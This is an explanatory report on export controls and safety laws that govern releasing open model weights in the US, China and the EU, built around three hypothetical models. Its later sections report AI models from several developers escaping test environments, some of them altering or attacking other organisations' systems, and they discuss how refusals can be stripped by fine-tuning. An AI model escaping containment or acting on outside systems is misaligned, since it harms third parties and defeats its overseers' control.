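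The constitutional argument matters more here than in most disputes with an agency because the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, exempts BIS's decisions from much of the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A developer could still argue that requiring a licence to publish violates the First Amendment right to free speech. American courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop people from speaking until an official gives permission.

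The closest cases come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software and counted posting its source code online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and no prompt review by a court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they decided. Courts may therefore find the *Bernstein* opinion persuasive, but they are not bound by it.

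In a 2000 ruling that still stands, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but also that the government may have an interest in regulating what the code does. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for his students, had brought the case, and the court sent it back for a lower court to weigh that interest against the speech protection under new rules. In 1996, a judge in Washington had ruled against Philip Karn, an engineer who could freely export a printed book of encryption code but not a disk with the same code. The judge upheld the restriction because it was aimed at the disk's function, although an appeals court later sent that case back as well.

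According to Tech Policy Press, the debates that followed these suits settled that the government can control intangible code. That seems right for software sent privately to a foreign customer, but the courts never finally decided whether the government can require a licence to publish software.

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, which programmers write and read. Nobody writes or reads billions of parameters, and most people who download them want to run the model. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A court could treat a narrow control on the weights of models with serious hacking ability the same way. But scientists publish weights so that others can examine and test them, which is close to Junger's purpose in posting his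 programs.

Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) that what an AI model writes is speech, not conduct. If courts agree, a developer could argue that banning the weights suppresses everything the model would write. But the government could answer that users can still get the same text from a hosted model. Disclosure requirements are easier to defend than a ban. In a ruling that did not concern weights, a federal judge found that California can probably require developers to describe their training data, partly because this informs customers, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

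In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Ben Vagle argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, though he thinks it unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to keep a ban in place, and prove there that the ban is justified. For weights, BIS might have 30 days to object, and would then have to justify its objection to a judge.

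Lutnick's letter had none of these protections, since it applied "until further notice" and left Anthropic to ask for permission. The government's best objection to a court deadline is that a judge who wrongly allowed publication could not undo it. A short freeze while the court decides would address much of that concern. Secret evidence about hacking or weapons would be harder to handle, although courts already have procedures for hearing it.

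### What controls can do after publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Joe Khawam argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, points to the places where people use AI: cloud services, programming interfaces, identity checks and monitoring tools. For example, a cloud company can refuse a suspicious customer even when the model is free to download.

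How much this achieves depends on the model's size. Model A's users can run it without a cloud company, but most of Model C's users would have to rent chips, which gives the cloud provider some chance to notice misuse. A foreign government could buy or borrow enough hardware, though, and chip controls would do little to stop an adversary that needs only a few dozen chips.

Export law can still cover what a developer has not published, such as a newer version of the model, its training code or private engineering advice. Section 744.6 of the EAR also restricts Americans from helping military-intelligence users in countries such as China, even if the item is not subject to the EAR. An American engineer might need a licence to help such a user adapt an open-weight model that the user could legally download.

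Requiring export licenses for downloads would defeat the purpose of open release. Just Security points out that developers would have to check who their users are, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

### Models A, B and C

Suppose American companies trained all three models. Model A used about a hundredth of the computing that ECCN 4E091 required, Model B about an eighth, and Model C a little over a third, so the entry would not have covered any of them even as closed models. Without that entry, the legal test does not depend on the models' size, Model B's ability to handle images, or Model C's range of languages.

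| Question | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Do the EAR cover the weights? | Yes | No |
| Does the control list name them? | No, so probably EAR99 | No longer matters |
| Does sending them abroad need a licence? | Only for embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients or prohibited uses | No |
| Could BIS require one by letter? | Yes, though it might not be able to stop publication | Only for versions still unpublished |

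Commerce gave no size threshold in Anthropic's case, and the reported concern was hacking ability. Model C would be the most likely of the three to prompt a letter, because more training usually brings more ability and fewer comparable models would already be online. Model A would be unlikely to prompt one unless its developer had made it unusually good at hacking. If tests show such ability in any of the three, the developer should expect government interest before release and get legal advice before sending the weights to foreign testers.

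A Chinese company that trained Model B or C outside the United States would mostly fall outside this test, especially now that § 734.9(l) no longer applies. Whether it could publish the weights would depend mainly on Chinese export law.

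## What China's draft export catalogue asks of large open models

China lists controlled technology in the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) maintains with the Ministry of Science and Technology. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the current version. The catalogue lists some technologies that no one may export and many more that companies may export only with approval. MOFCOM last changed it in July 2025, adding methods of making lithium-ion batteries.

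On 16 October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 in AI and the rest in medicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a law firm's note of 3 December, still calls the proposal a consultation draft, so its bans and licensing requirements are not yet binding. But the announcement also ordered companies to register exports of the same technologies, with immediate effect.

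### The registration duty that already applies

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register on MOFCOM's online platform before it exports any of the 40 technologies. This also applies to exports it had started but not finished by 16 October. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reprints MOFCOM's answers to reporters about this duty in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Each company judges for itself whether its technology is on the list. It must register if it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses technology in China for use abroad, or comes under a foreign owner or controller. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice.

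ChinaTalk connects the provision on foreign owners to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. A Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. Under the draft, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company had first moved abroad.

Posting weights on a public page probably counts as licensing, though MOFCOM doesn't name it among its cases. JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, gives the licensing of model weights as an example of letting foreigners use domestic technology, and an open-weight release comes with a licence that lets people in any country use the model. ChinaTalk also notes that the registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. Other parts of the form fit open releases badly, because they ask for the recipient, the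 user and the end use, which a developer that publishes weights doesn't know.

JT&N stresses that registration is different from an export licence, and that having to register a technology doesn't mean it is already in the catalogue. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and thinks Beijing is collecting data on what leaves the country before deciding what to license.

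### Two trillion parameters, 10^26 FLOP or a top-ten place

JT&N counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the 23 AI entries. The most important entry for open releases would require a licence to export the core technology of large models, including the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), underlying source code, architecture, and techniques for faster training and use. It would apply to any model that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures.

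Sources disagree on whether size alone would make a model subject to a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) joins the parameter test to a separate entry on sensitive training data, so that a model would need a licence only if it met both conditions. On that reading, a developer with no sensitive data could export a model of any size without a licence. However, two law firms' summaries, JT&N's and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), treat size and data as separate grounds. JT&N adds that the exceptions in the data entry do not exempt a model from the size tests. The law firms are more likely to be right, since they work through the entries in detail.

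No released Chinese model is known to meet the draft's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. ChinaTalk points out that a Californian law uses the same threshold, and the repealed American control on closed weights used it too. The most heavily trained Chinese models used about a fifth as much compute. A Chinese developer can rent at most roughly 750 H100s at one site without a US licence, and at 35 per cent of peak speed they would take about 12 years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

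Four Chinese models meet the parameter test: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The parameter and FLOP tests give different results because inactive parameters add little to FLOP. A dense model with 2 trillion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP after 8.3 trillion training tokens, less than a third of what Model A used. If only 5 per cent of its parameters were active, it would need 167 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as Model C used. Chinese developers favour mixture-of-experts models, so they will usually pass 2 trillion parameters long before they approach 10^26 FLOP.

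More models will probably cross the parameter threshold soon. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above 1 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed 2 trillion. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. A fixed threshold that covers a few flagship models in 2026 could cover most flagships within a couple of years. MOFCOM says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, but it has not said when it would raise the threshold.

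The ranking test is the hardest to apply. According to ChinaTalk, the draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream Chinese and foreign testing organisations and by large industrial platforms. The measures include overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, and the list ends with "or others". The draft names no ranking body, and existing rankings often differ because they use different tests. A top-ten place on one narrow measure could be enough, so a cheap, popular model might qualify on usage even if many others were more capable.

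Akin reports that a model's rank at the time of export is the one that counts. A model published on the day it is announced may have no rank, because nobody has used it yet and independent testers may not have scored it. If a more cautious developer first offers the model through its own servers for a few months, testers have time to rank it, and the developer might then need a licence for weights it could have published without one on the first day. MOFCOM probably doesn't intend this, but it did not address it in its answers to reporters.

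### How the draft treats open release

In American law, posting weights on an open website takes them out of the export rules. The Chinese draft's controls don't apply to weights that have already entered the public domain through an open release, but publishing restricted weights for the first time would still be an export. MOFCOM promises "automatic licensing and other measures" for these first releases, according to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The ministry says this would basically let a company export as soon as it reports the release.

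Developers have a reason to publish quickly because, as ChinaTalk observes, a company can keep a model above the thresholds outside the controls by publishing it before the catalogue becomes final. The exclusion would cover only what the company had published, so its private training code and unpublished checkpoints would still need a licence if the model met one of the tests.

MOFCOM mainly considers whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a model through an app, a website or an API receives only its answers, so the draft leaves hosted services outside the large-model controls. This approach is almost the reverse of the US order to Anthropic. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the proposals separate model weights from the services built on them.

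If the company puts the weights on a server abroad, that is an export even if the company owns the server. For Model C, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, the draft would work as follows:

| How foreigners get to use Model C | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| App or programming interface run from China | Outside the large-model controls |
| Weights on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with automatic licensing promised |
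| Weights sent privately to one foreign customer | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| First open release of the weights | Export, with automatic licensing promised |
| Download of weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

As in American law, publishing the weights to everyone would be easier than sending them to one customer.

The ordinary licensing procedure would hardly suit an open release, because a developer that publishes weights has nobody to negotiate with and no contract to sign. Automatic licensing would need its own procedure. Under the ordinary one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the exporter applies before it begins substantive negotiations, and the local authorities have 30 business days to decide. After signing a contract, it applies again, and MOFCOM has another 15 business days. Together, these steps could take nine weeks, not counting the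 negotiations.

MOFCOM has not released all the details of that procedure, according to Akin. JT&N warns companies not to treat the promised measures as exemptions already in force, because they depend on the final catalogue and the rules for applying it. The ministry also doesn't define an open-source release in its answers. If it required training data and code as well as weights, the promise would cover few Chinese releases.

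The promise of automatic licensing may also leave out some developers that train abroad. It covers computing centres that Chinese companies build and run overseas, and joint research using foreign resources. It does not mention clusters rented from foreign companies, which Moonshot reportedly prefers. If Moonshot sent restricted source code to such a cluster, it might need an ordinary licence. MOFCOM presented its list as examples, so it could still include rented clusters.

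The exclusion for lightweight models on phones and other devices is vague too. JT&N thinks a compressed or distilled version might qualify when the full weights would not, but it advises companies not to rely on calling a product an "on-device model".

### Training data, cyberattacks and minority languages

Some of the proposed entries would apply regardless of a model's size. The draft would ban exports of large models that provide services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. Models trained on "important data" would need a licence. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. These entries would apply even if the data stayed in China. JT&N gives the example of a company that trains a model on important data in China and sends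 only the weights to a foreign customer.

JT&N describes two exceptions for important data. The first covers data the public can lawfully obtain. The second applies only if important data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the data the developer used and did not substantially improve research ability in the field's core technology. The developer must also have taken the necessary security measures, and the model must not reproduce the important data in its output.

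The 0.1 per cent limit is generous for large models. If MOFCOM counts in tokens, Model A could be trained on 30 billion tokens of important data, or about 300,000 books of ordinary length, and Model C on twice as many. The other conditions would therefore matter more. Showing that an open-weight model does not reproduce its training data would be especially difficult, because users can keep questioning it privately or fine-tune it to extract the data.

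The draft would ban exports of AI technology that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if the technology meets set thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, which defenders also use, would require only a licence. According to Akin, automatic licensing applies only to restricted technologies, so it could cover an open release of a vulnerability-finding tool but not of a banned malware tool.

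It is unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that can write good malware. JT&N advises companies to consider a system's measured performance, actual functions and intended use rather than its name. A general-purpose model's intended use seems to keep it outside the ban, but a strong model's measured performance might bring it within. If the ban applied, the developer could not legally publish the weights at all. Separate entries would ban exports of high-performance agents (AI systems that carry out tasks using other software) for the same sensitive systems, and require licences for some of the techniques behind agents.

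The draft may also affect multilingual models, because it would require a licence for technology that translates Chinese and ethnic minority languages above a set level of performance. ChinaTalk calls this a surprise addition and groups it with the controls that mainly protect state security. MOFCOM doesn't explain it in its answers. One plausible reason is that good translation from Uyghur or Tibetan would help foreign governments follow what people in those regions write and say.

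This entry is awkward for developers of general-purpose models because models trained on text in many languages learn to translate even if nobody intended them to. Before release, developers would have to test how well their models translate the languages that the final entry covers. Even a small model might need a licence if it scored well, although automatic licensing should be available for an open release.

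Image capabilities alone don't seem to bring a model under the draft catalogue. The image and video entries that Akin lists cover detecting synthetic media and hiding information in pictures.

### Models A, B and C

If Chinese companies trained all three models in China without core or important data, only Model C would meet a size test, the one for parameter count.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
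|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 10^26 FLOP threshold | 1% | 12% | 36% |
| Share of the 2 trillion parameter threshold | 6% | 50% | 120% |
| World top ten on some measure | Possible, perhaps on training efficiency | Possible, perhaps on reading images | Possible, perhaps on overall performance |
| Minority-language translation | Only if it scores above the threshold | Only if it scores above the threshold | The same, but more likely because it is multilingual |

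If Model C's developer publishes the weights now, it should register first. Once the draft became final, it would need a licence. The developers of Models A and B would have to check rankings shortly before release and keep dated records of the results. A private export of either model's weights would need no licence if that model ranked outside the top ten and met no other entry. The developer would only have to file the contract with MOFCOM within 60 days of its taking effect.

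### An end to large open releases, or mild supervision

On the more pessimistic reading, the draft could end the release of China's largest models as open weights. The Straits Times expects restrictions on sending very large models abroad to hamper development, because Chinese companies keep training bigger ones. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told the newspaper that the proposal was "more than routine maintenance". *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty for Indian businesses that build on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The legal change supports these worries, because once MOFCOM can license the weights of large models, it can also refuse to. It could probably also make automatic licensing slower or narrower without amending the catalogue.

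MOFCOM describes much milder rules, under which most AI technology will remain free to export, and says it wants to support open-source development. Some evidence suggests it is acting accordingly. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to a Hong Kong financial news report, etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). The account also quoted two Beijing lawyers who said the ministries had adjusted the draft over several months in response to companies' concerns.

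A state outlet has an interest in calming foreign customers, and etnet's report does not name the models. ChinaTalk found no DeepSeek model above 2 trillion parameters, so the company's experience suggests that registration is quick but is little evidence of how MOFCOM would treat a model that meets the parameter threshold. unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reported China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview as an open-weight release on 29 November. That release is also little evidence of how MOFCOM would treat such a model, because Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters, about a seventh of the threshold.

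MOFCOM's previous large revision also somewhat supports the milder reading. *因时而变*, a note from the law firm Han Kun (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024), explains that the ministry consulted on a draft at the end of 2022 and published the final catalogue on 21 December 2023. Before publishing it, the ministry narrowed or clarified some of the new entries on frontier technology after comments from industry. The 2026 draft could change in the same way, perhaps by defining the ranking test or raising the parameter threshold. If the process took as long, the new catalogue would not become final until about October 2027.

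Companies that want to publish weights in the near future will probably face mild supervision. MOFCOM reserved its easiest treatment for open release, and the ordinary licence would mostly affect private transfers to foreign customers. That could change if relations with the United States worsened or a Chinese open model caused serious harm, since licensing lets MOFCOM act quickly. The best test will be the first open release above 2 trillion parameters after the catalogue becomes final. A refusal or a wait of several months would be strong evidence for the pessimistic reading. A general fall in open releases would be weaker evidence, because Chinese developers have recently changed what they publish even without a final rule.

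## What European and American safety laws require before release

Even when export controls allow a developer to release its weights, the developer must follow the safety laws of the places where people download them. The EU's AI Act has the widest reach because it applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. American states regulate only the models trained with the most computing power, and the federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. These laws mostly require documents, tests and notices, and companies that don't comply risk fines. None of them requires official approval before a developer publishes weights.

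### The AI Act's duties for every general-purpose model

The Act's rules for models cover those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission generally includes a model if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or images or video from a written description. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules, however much computing went into training it. Model A, the smallest of the three examples, took about 11 times the threshold amount of computing to train.

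Under the EU AI Act, uploading weights to a public repository counts as placing a model on the EU market, even if the download is free. The developer, not the site hosting the file, is responsible as the model's "provider". A developer can avoid this role by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider.

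Providers have had four main duties since 2 August 2025. They must keep technical documentation of how they trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must give companies that build on the model the information those companies need. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. They must publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. For models released before August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

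### What the open-source exemption lifts

A qualifying open release exempts the provider from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. The Commission reasons that published weights, architecture and usage information already give outsiders much of the transparency that the documentation would. But weights reveal little about the training data or copyright compliance, so the copyright policy and the training summary are still required.

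The licence must be free and open-source in the Act's sense, but the Commission accepts some conditions. A licence can require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on the same terms. It can also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups.

The developer may verify users before they download, as long as it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. In the United States, however, approving each applicant may take a release outside the "published" exclusion from export control. A developer that wants both the European and American benefits is safer with a download page that doesn't require approval.

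The Commission considers a model monetised if users must buy support to get it, or can reach it only through a website that shows paid advertisements. It generally treats a demand for personal data the same way, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. A developer that requires users to fill in a form collecting email addresses for marketing could therefore lose the exemption. Developers may sell an optional hosted version or a premium add-on if the free download remains fully usable.

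The provider must also publish, along with the weights, the information others need to use the model, including its input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into other software.

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, which the Act presumes to include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The exemption is justified by transparency, which doesn't reduce the danger of a model's abilities. Publishing the weights may increase that danger because it can't be undone.

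If a model is above the threshold, its provider is no longer exempt from the documentation duties. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack.

These duties begin long before release. The Commission expects a provider to estimate its total compute before the main pretraining run, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. A provider with a lower estimate must keep checking its total, because its own later training of the same model adds to it.

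A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, but it has to show that the model falls short of the most advanced models. It can't rely on planned safeguards, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. Model B's developer would have a reasonable case, since the model is only 20 per cent over the threshold and the Commission considers the size of the excess. The Commission also accepts that the standard for "most advanced" rises over time, which would help too. Model C's developer would have a weaker case at 3.6 times the threshold, but could still submit benchmark results showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

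The threshold of 10^25 FLOP appears unchanged as of early December 2026. The Commission can amend it through a delegated act, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). He expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It also added bans, including one on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images.

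If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, all three example models could keep the exemption, but a developer planning a release now can't count on that change.

### What the Code of Practice asks before weights go public

The Act states the systemic-risk duties in general terms. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns them into specific steps. Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, while other providers must show in their own way that they comply with the Act and may get more requests for information.

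Several prominent developers of open models have not signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Meta has not signed, and the European Commission's list of signatories doesn't include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. Mistral, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

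A signatory with a systemic-risk model writes a safety framework and examines the model for four dangers: offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It compares the estimated risks with measurable criteria it set in advance, and prepares a report for the AI Office before release. It must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless an exception applies.

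For open releases, the hardest requirement to meet is that safeguards must withstand deliberate attack, including fine-tuning, given how the provider plans to distribute the model. Filters on the provider's own servers don't help once other people run the weights. If no safeguard would survive a short round of fine-tuning, the provider has to show that the risk is acceptable without one, which will depend mostly on what the model can do. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open weights are hard to monitor after release, the Code steers their providers towards safeguards before publication, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the models.

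The duty to report serious incidents continues after release. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a signatory has two days to report an incident affecting critical infrastructure and must keep records of its safety work for at least ten years. Without usage logs, the provider of an open model may learn of such an incident from the victim or the press.

### When a comparable public model lowers the burden

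The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The provider can skip the external evaluation and does not have to publish summaries of its framework and report. To qualify, the provider compares the two models' benchmark scores and characteristics such as architecture. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider usually knows enough to make this comparison only with its own models, or potentially with open-weight models, which anyone can examine.

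A similar open model is therefore not enough on its own. If Model B scored the same as a Chinese model that nobody had assessed under the Code, the similarity would show only that the two might be equally dangerous. Model B's developer would do better to compare it with an assessed model. A later release could in turn be compared with Model B, so the first careful assessment would also help other developers.

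A separate rule on theft lifts the Code's security requirements from a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little. If a model is still ahead of the public ones, the provider must protect its weights until it publishes them. This rule is much easier to meet because the public model only has to be more capable, not safe. The provider must still assess what its own release would add.

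### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August.

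According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The second set is more relevant to small open-weight developers, because the open-source exemption doesn't remove the duty to publish a summary. Model A's developer could get such a request even though it doesn't have to give the AI Office a technical file.

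In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. Those models were closed, but the resulting dispute over whether the Act applies during testing also matters to open-weight developers. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission will not enforce the rules during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that view, an escape during pre-release hacking tests could lead the AI Office to intervene before the developer releases the weights.

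The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It is still untested how strictly the Commission will apply the Code to a model with public weights.

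### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

To avoid regulating everyone who modifies an open model, the Commission treats them as new providers only if their changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb is that a change is significant if it used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

Few companies will reach the rule's threshold. A company would have to continue training Model A on about 10 trillion tokens, or Model C on 20 trillion. Fine-tuning Model A on a billion tokens is only a ten-thousandth of the training needed to reach it.

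The threshold can be lower if the original developer doesn't disclose its training compute. If a modifier can neither find nor estimate that figure, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. A company modifying Model C would then become a provider after training on 5.6 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, and one modifying Model A after less than 1 trillion. Publishing the training compute takes a developer little effort and lets its users modify the model much more before they become providers.

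New providers' documentation, copyright policy and data summary only need to cover the modification. But anyone whose modification of a systemic-risk model passes the threshold becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model, and must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

The rule is poorly suited to the most worrying kind of modification, removing a model's refusals, because this takes very little compute and would stay far below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still argue that the change significantly altered the systemic risk, since the threshold is only indicative, but finding and fining an anonymous user would be harder. The Commission justifies the rule partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of large modifications, which suggests that it expects the provider to foresee the effects of small ones.

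### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the law's duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident.

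Every developer of such a model, whatever its revenue, must publish a report that describes the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the languages and output types it supports when it deploys the model. The developer must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

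SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which fits a weight release well. The law doesn't forbid releasing weights, and the security practices in a company's framework cover only unreleased weights.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have affected open releases most, because a developer can't correct a mistake after publishing the weights. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a disclosure-based law closer to California's, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. It is stricter than California's in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, repeat violations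 can cost $3 million, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Like SB 53, the act has no general exemption for open weights.

Illinois has its own frontier-safety measure, SB 315. A developer whose model is trained with more than 10^26 FLOP should check the current text of SB 315, because complying with California's law may not be enough.

### Models A, B and C

The table assumes that each developer publishes under a qualifying open-source licence and that no later training adds much to the pretraining total.

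| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Against the EU's 10^25 threshold | 11% of it | 20% above it | 3.6 times it |
| EU open-source exemption | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Main EU duties | Copyright policy, training summary | All general duties, notification, systemic-risk duties | Same as Model B |
| A fine-tuner becomes a provider above | 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
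| Distance below a 10^26 threshold | 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None | None | None |

Model B's developer could have kept the exemption by pretraining on 33 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion. Later training phases also count toward the limit, so with 5 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, it would have had to stop pretraining at about 27 trillion. Whether avoiding the extra duties justifies releasing a weaker model depends on the company. A large company with a safety team may hardly notice the duties, but a small laboratory could find them harder than the training.

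Model C's developer would have to train it on over 100 trillion more tokens to reach the American threshold. The model could have dangerous abilities long before then, and neither state law would require the developer to report them.

### The federal review and the White House accord

No general federal law requires safety tests before a release. The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary cyber review, but little is public about how the administration's review programme works. In the opinion piece *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the programme apparently excludes open-weight models, both American and Chinese. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese open models. He wrote in August and was not certain of the exclusion, so a developer should ask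 before relying on it.

If MacCarthy is right, a developer of open weights doesn't have to decide whether to give officials a month's notice of its plans, but it also doesn't get a government check that its closed competitors do. He calls the programme voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate could face export controls. An open-weight developer faces the same threat until it publishes its weights.

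MacCarthy thinks excluding open-weight models from review is a mistake, and uses Meta as his example. During a test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would apparently have exempted it from review. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, but it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

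A review of an open model can measure what the model is able to do with its safeguards removed. That is more useful than a review of the safeguards themselves, and it has to happen before publication. It is also the better answer to the usual objection that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can strip them out in minutes. MacCarthy replies to this objection that people can also remove the safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. His reply is only partly convincing, because a closed model's developer can watch for such attempts and cut off the account.

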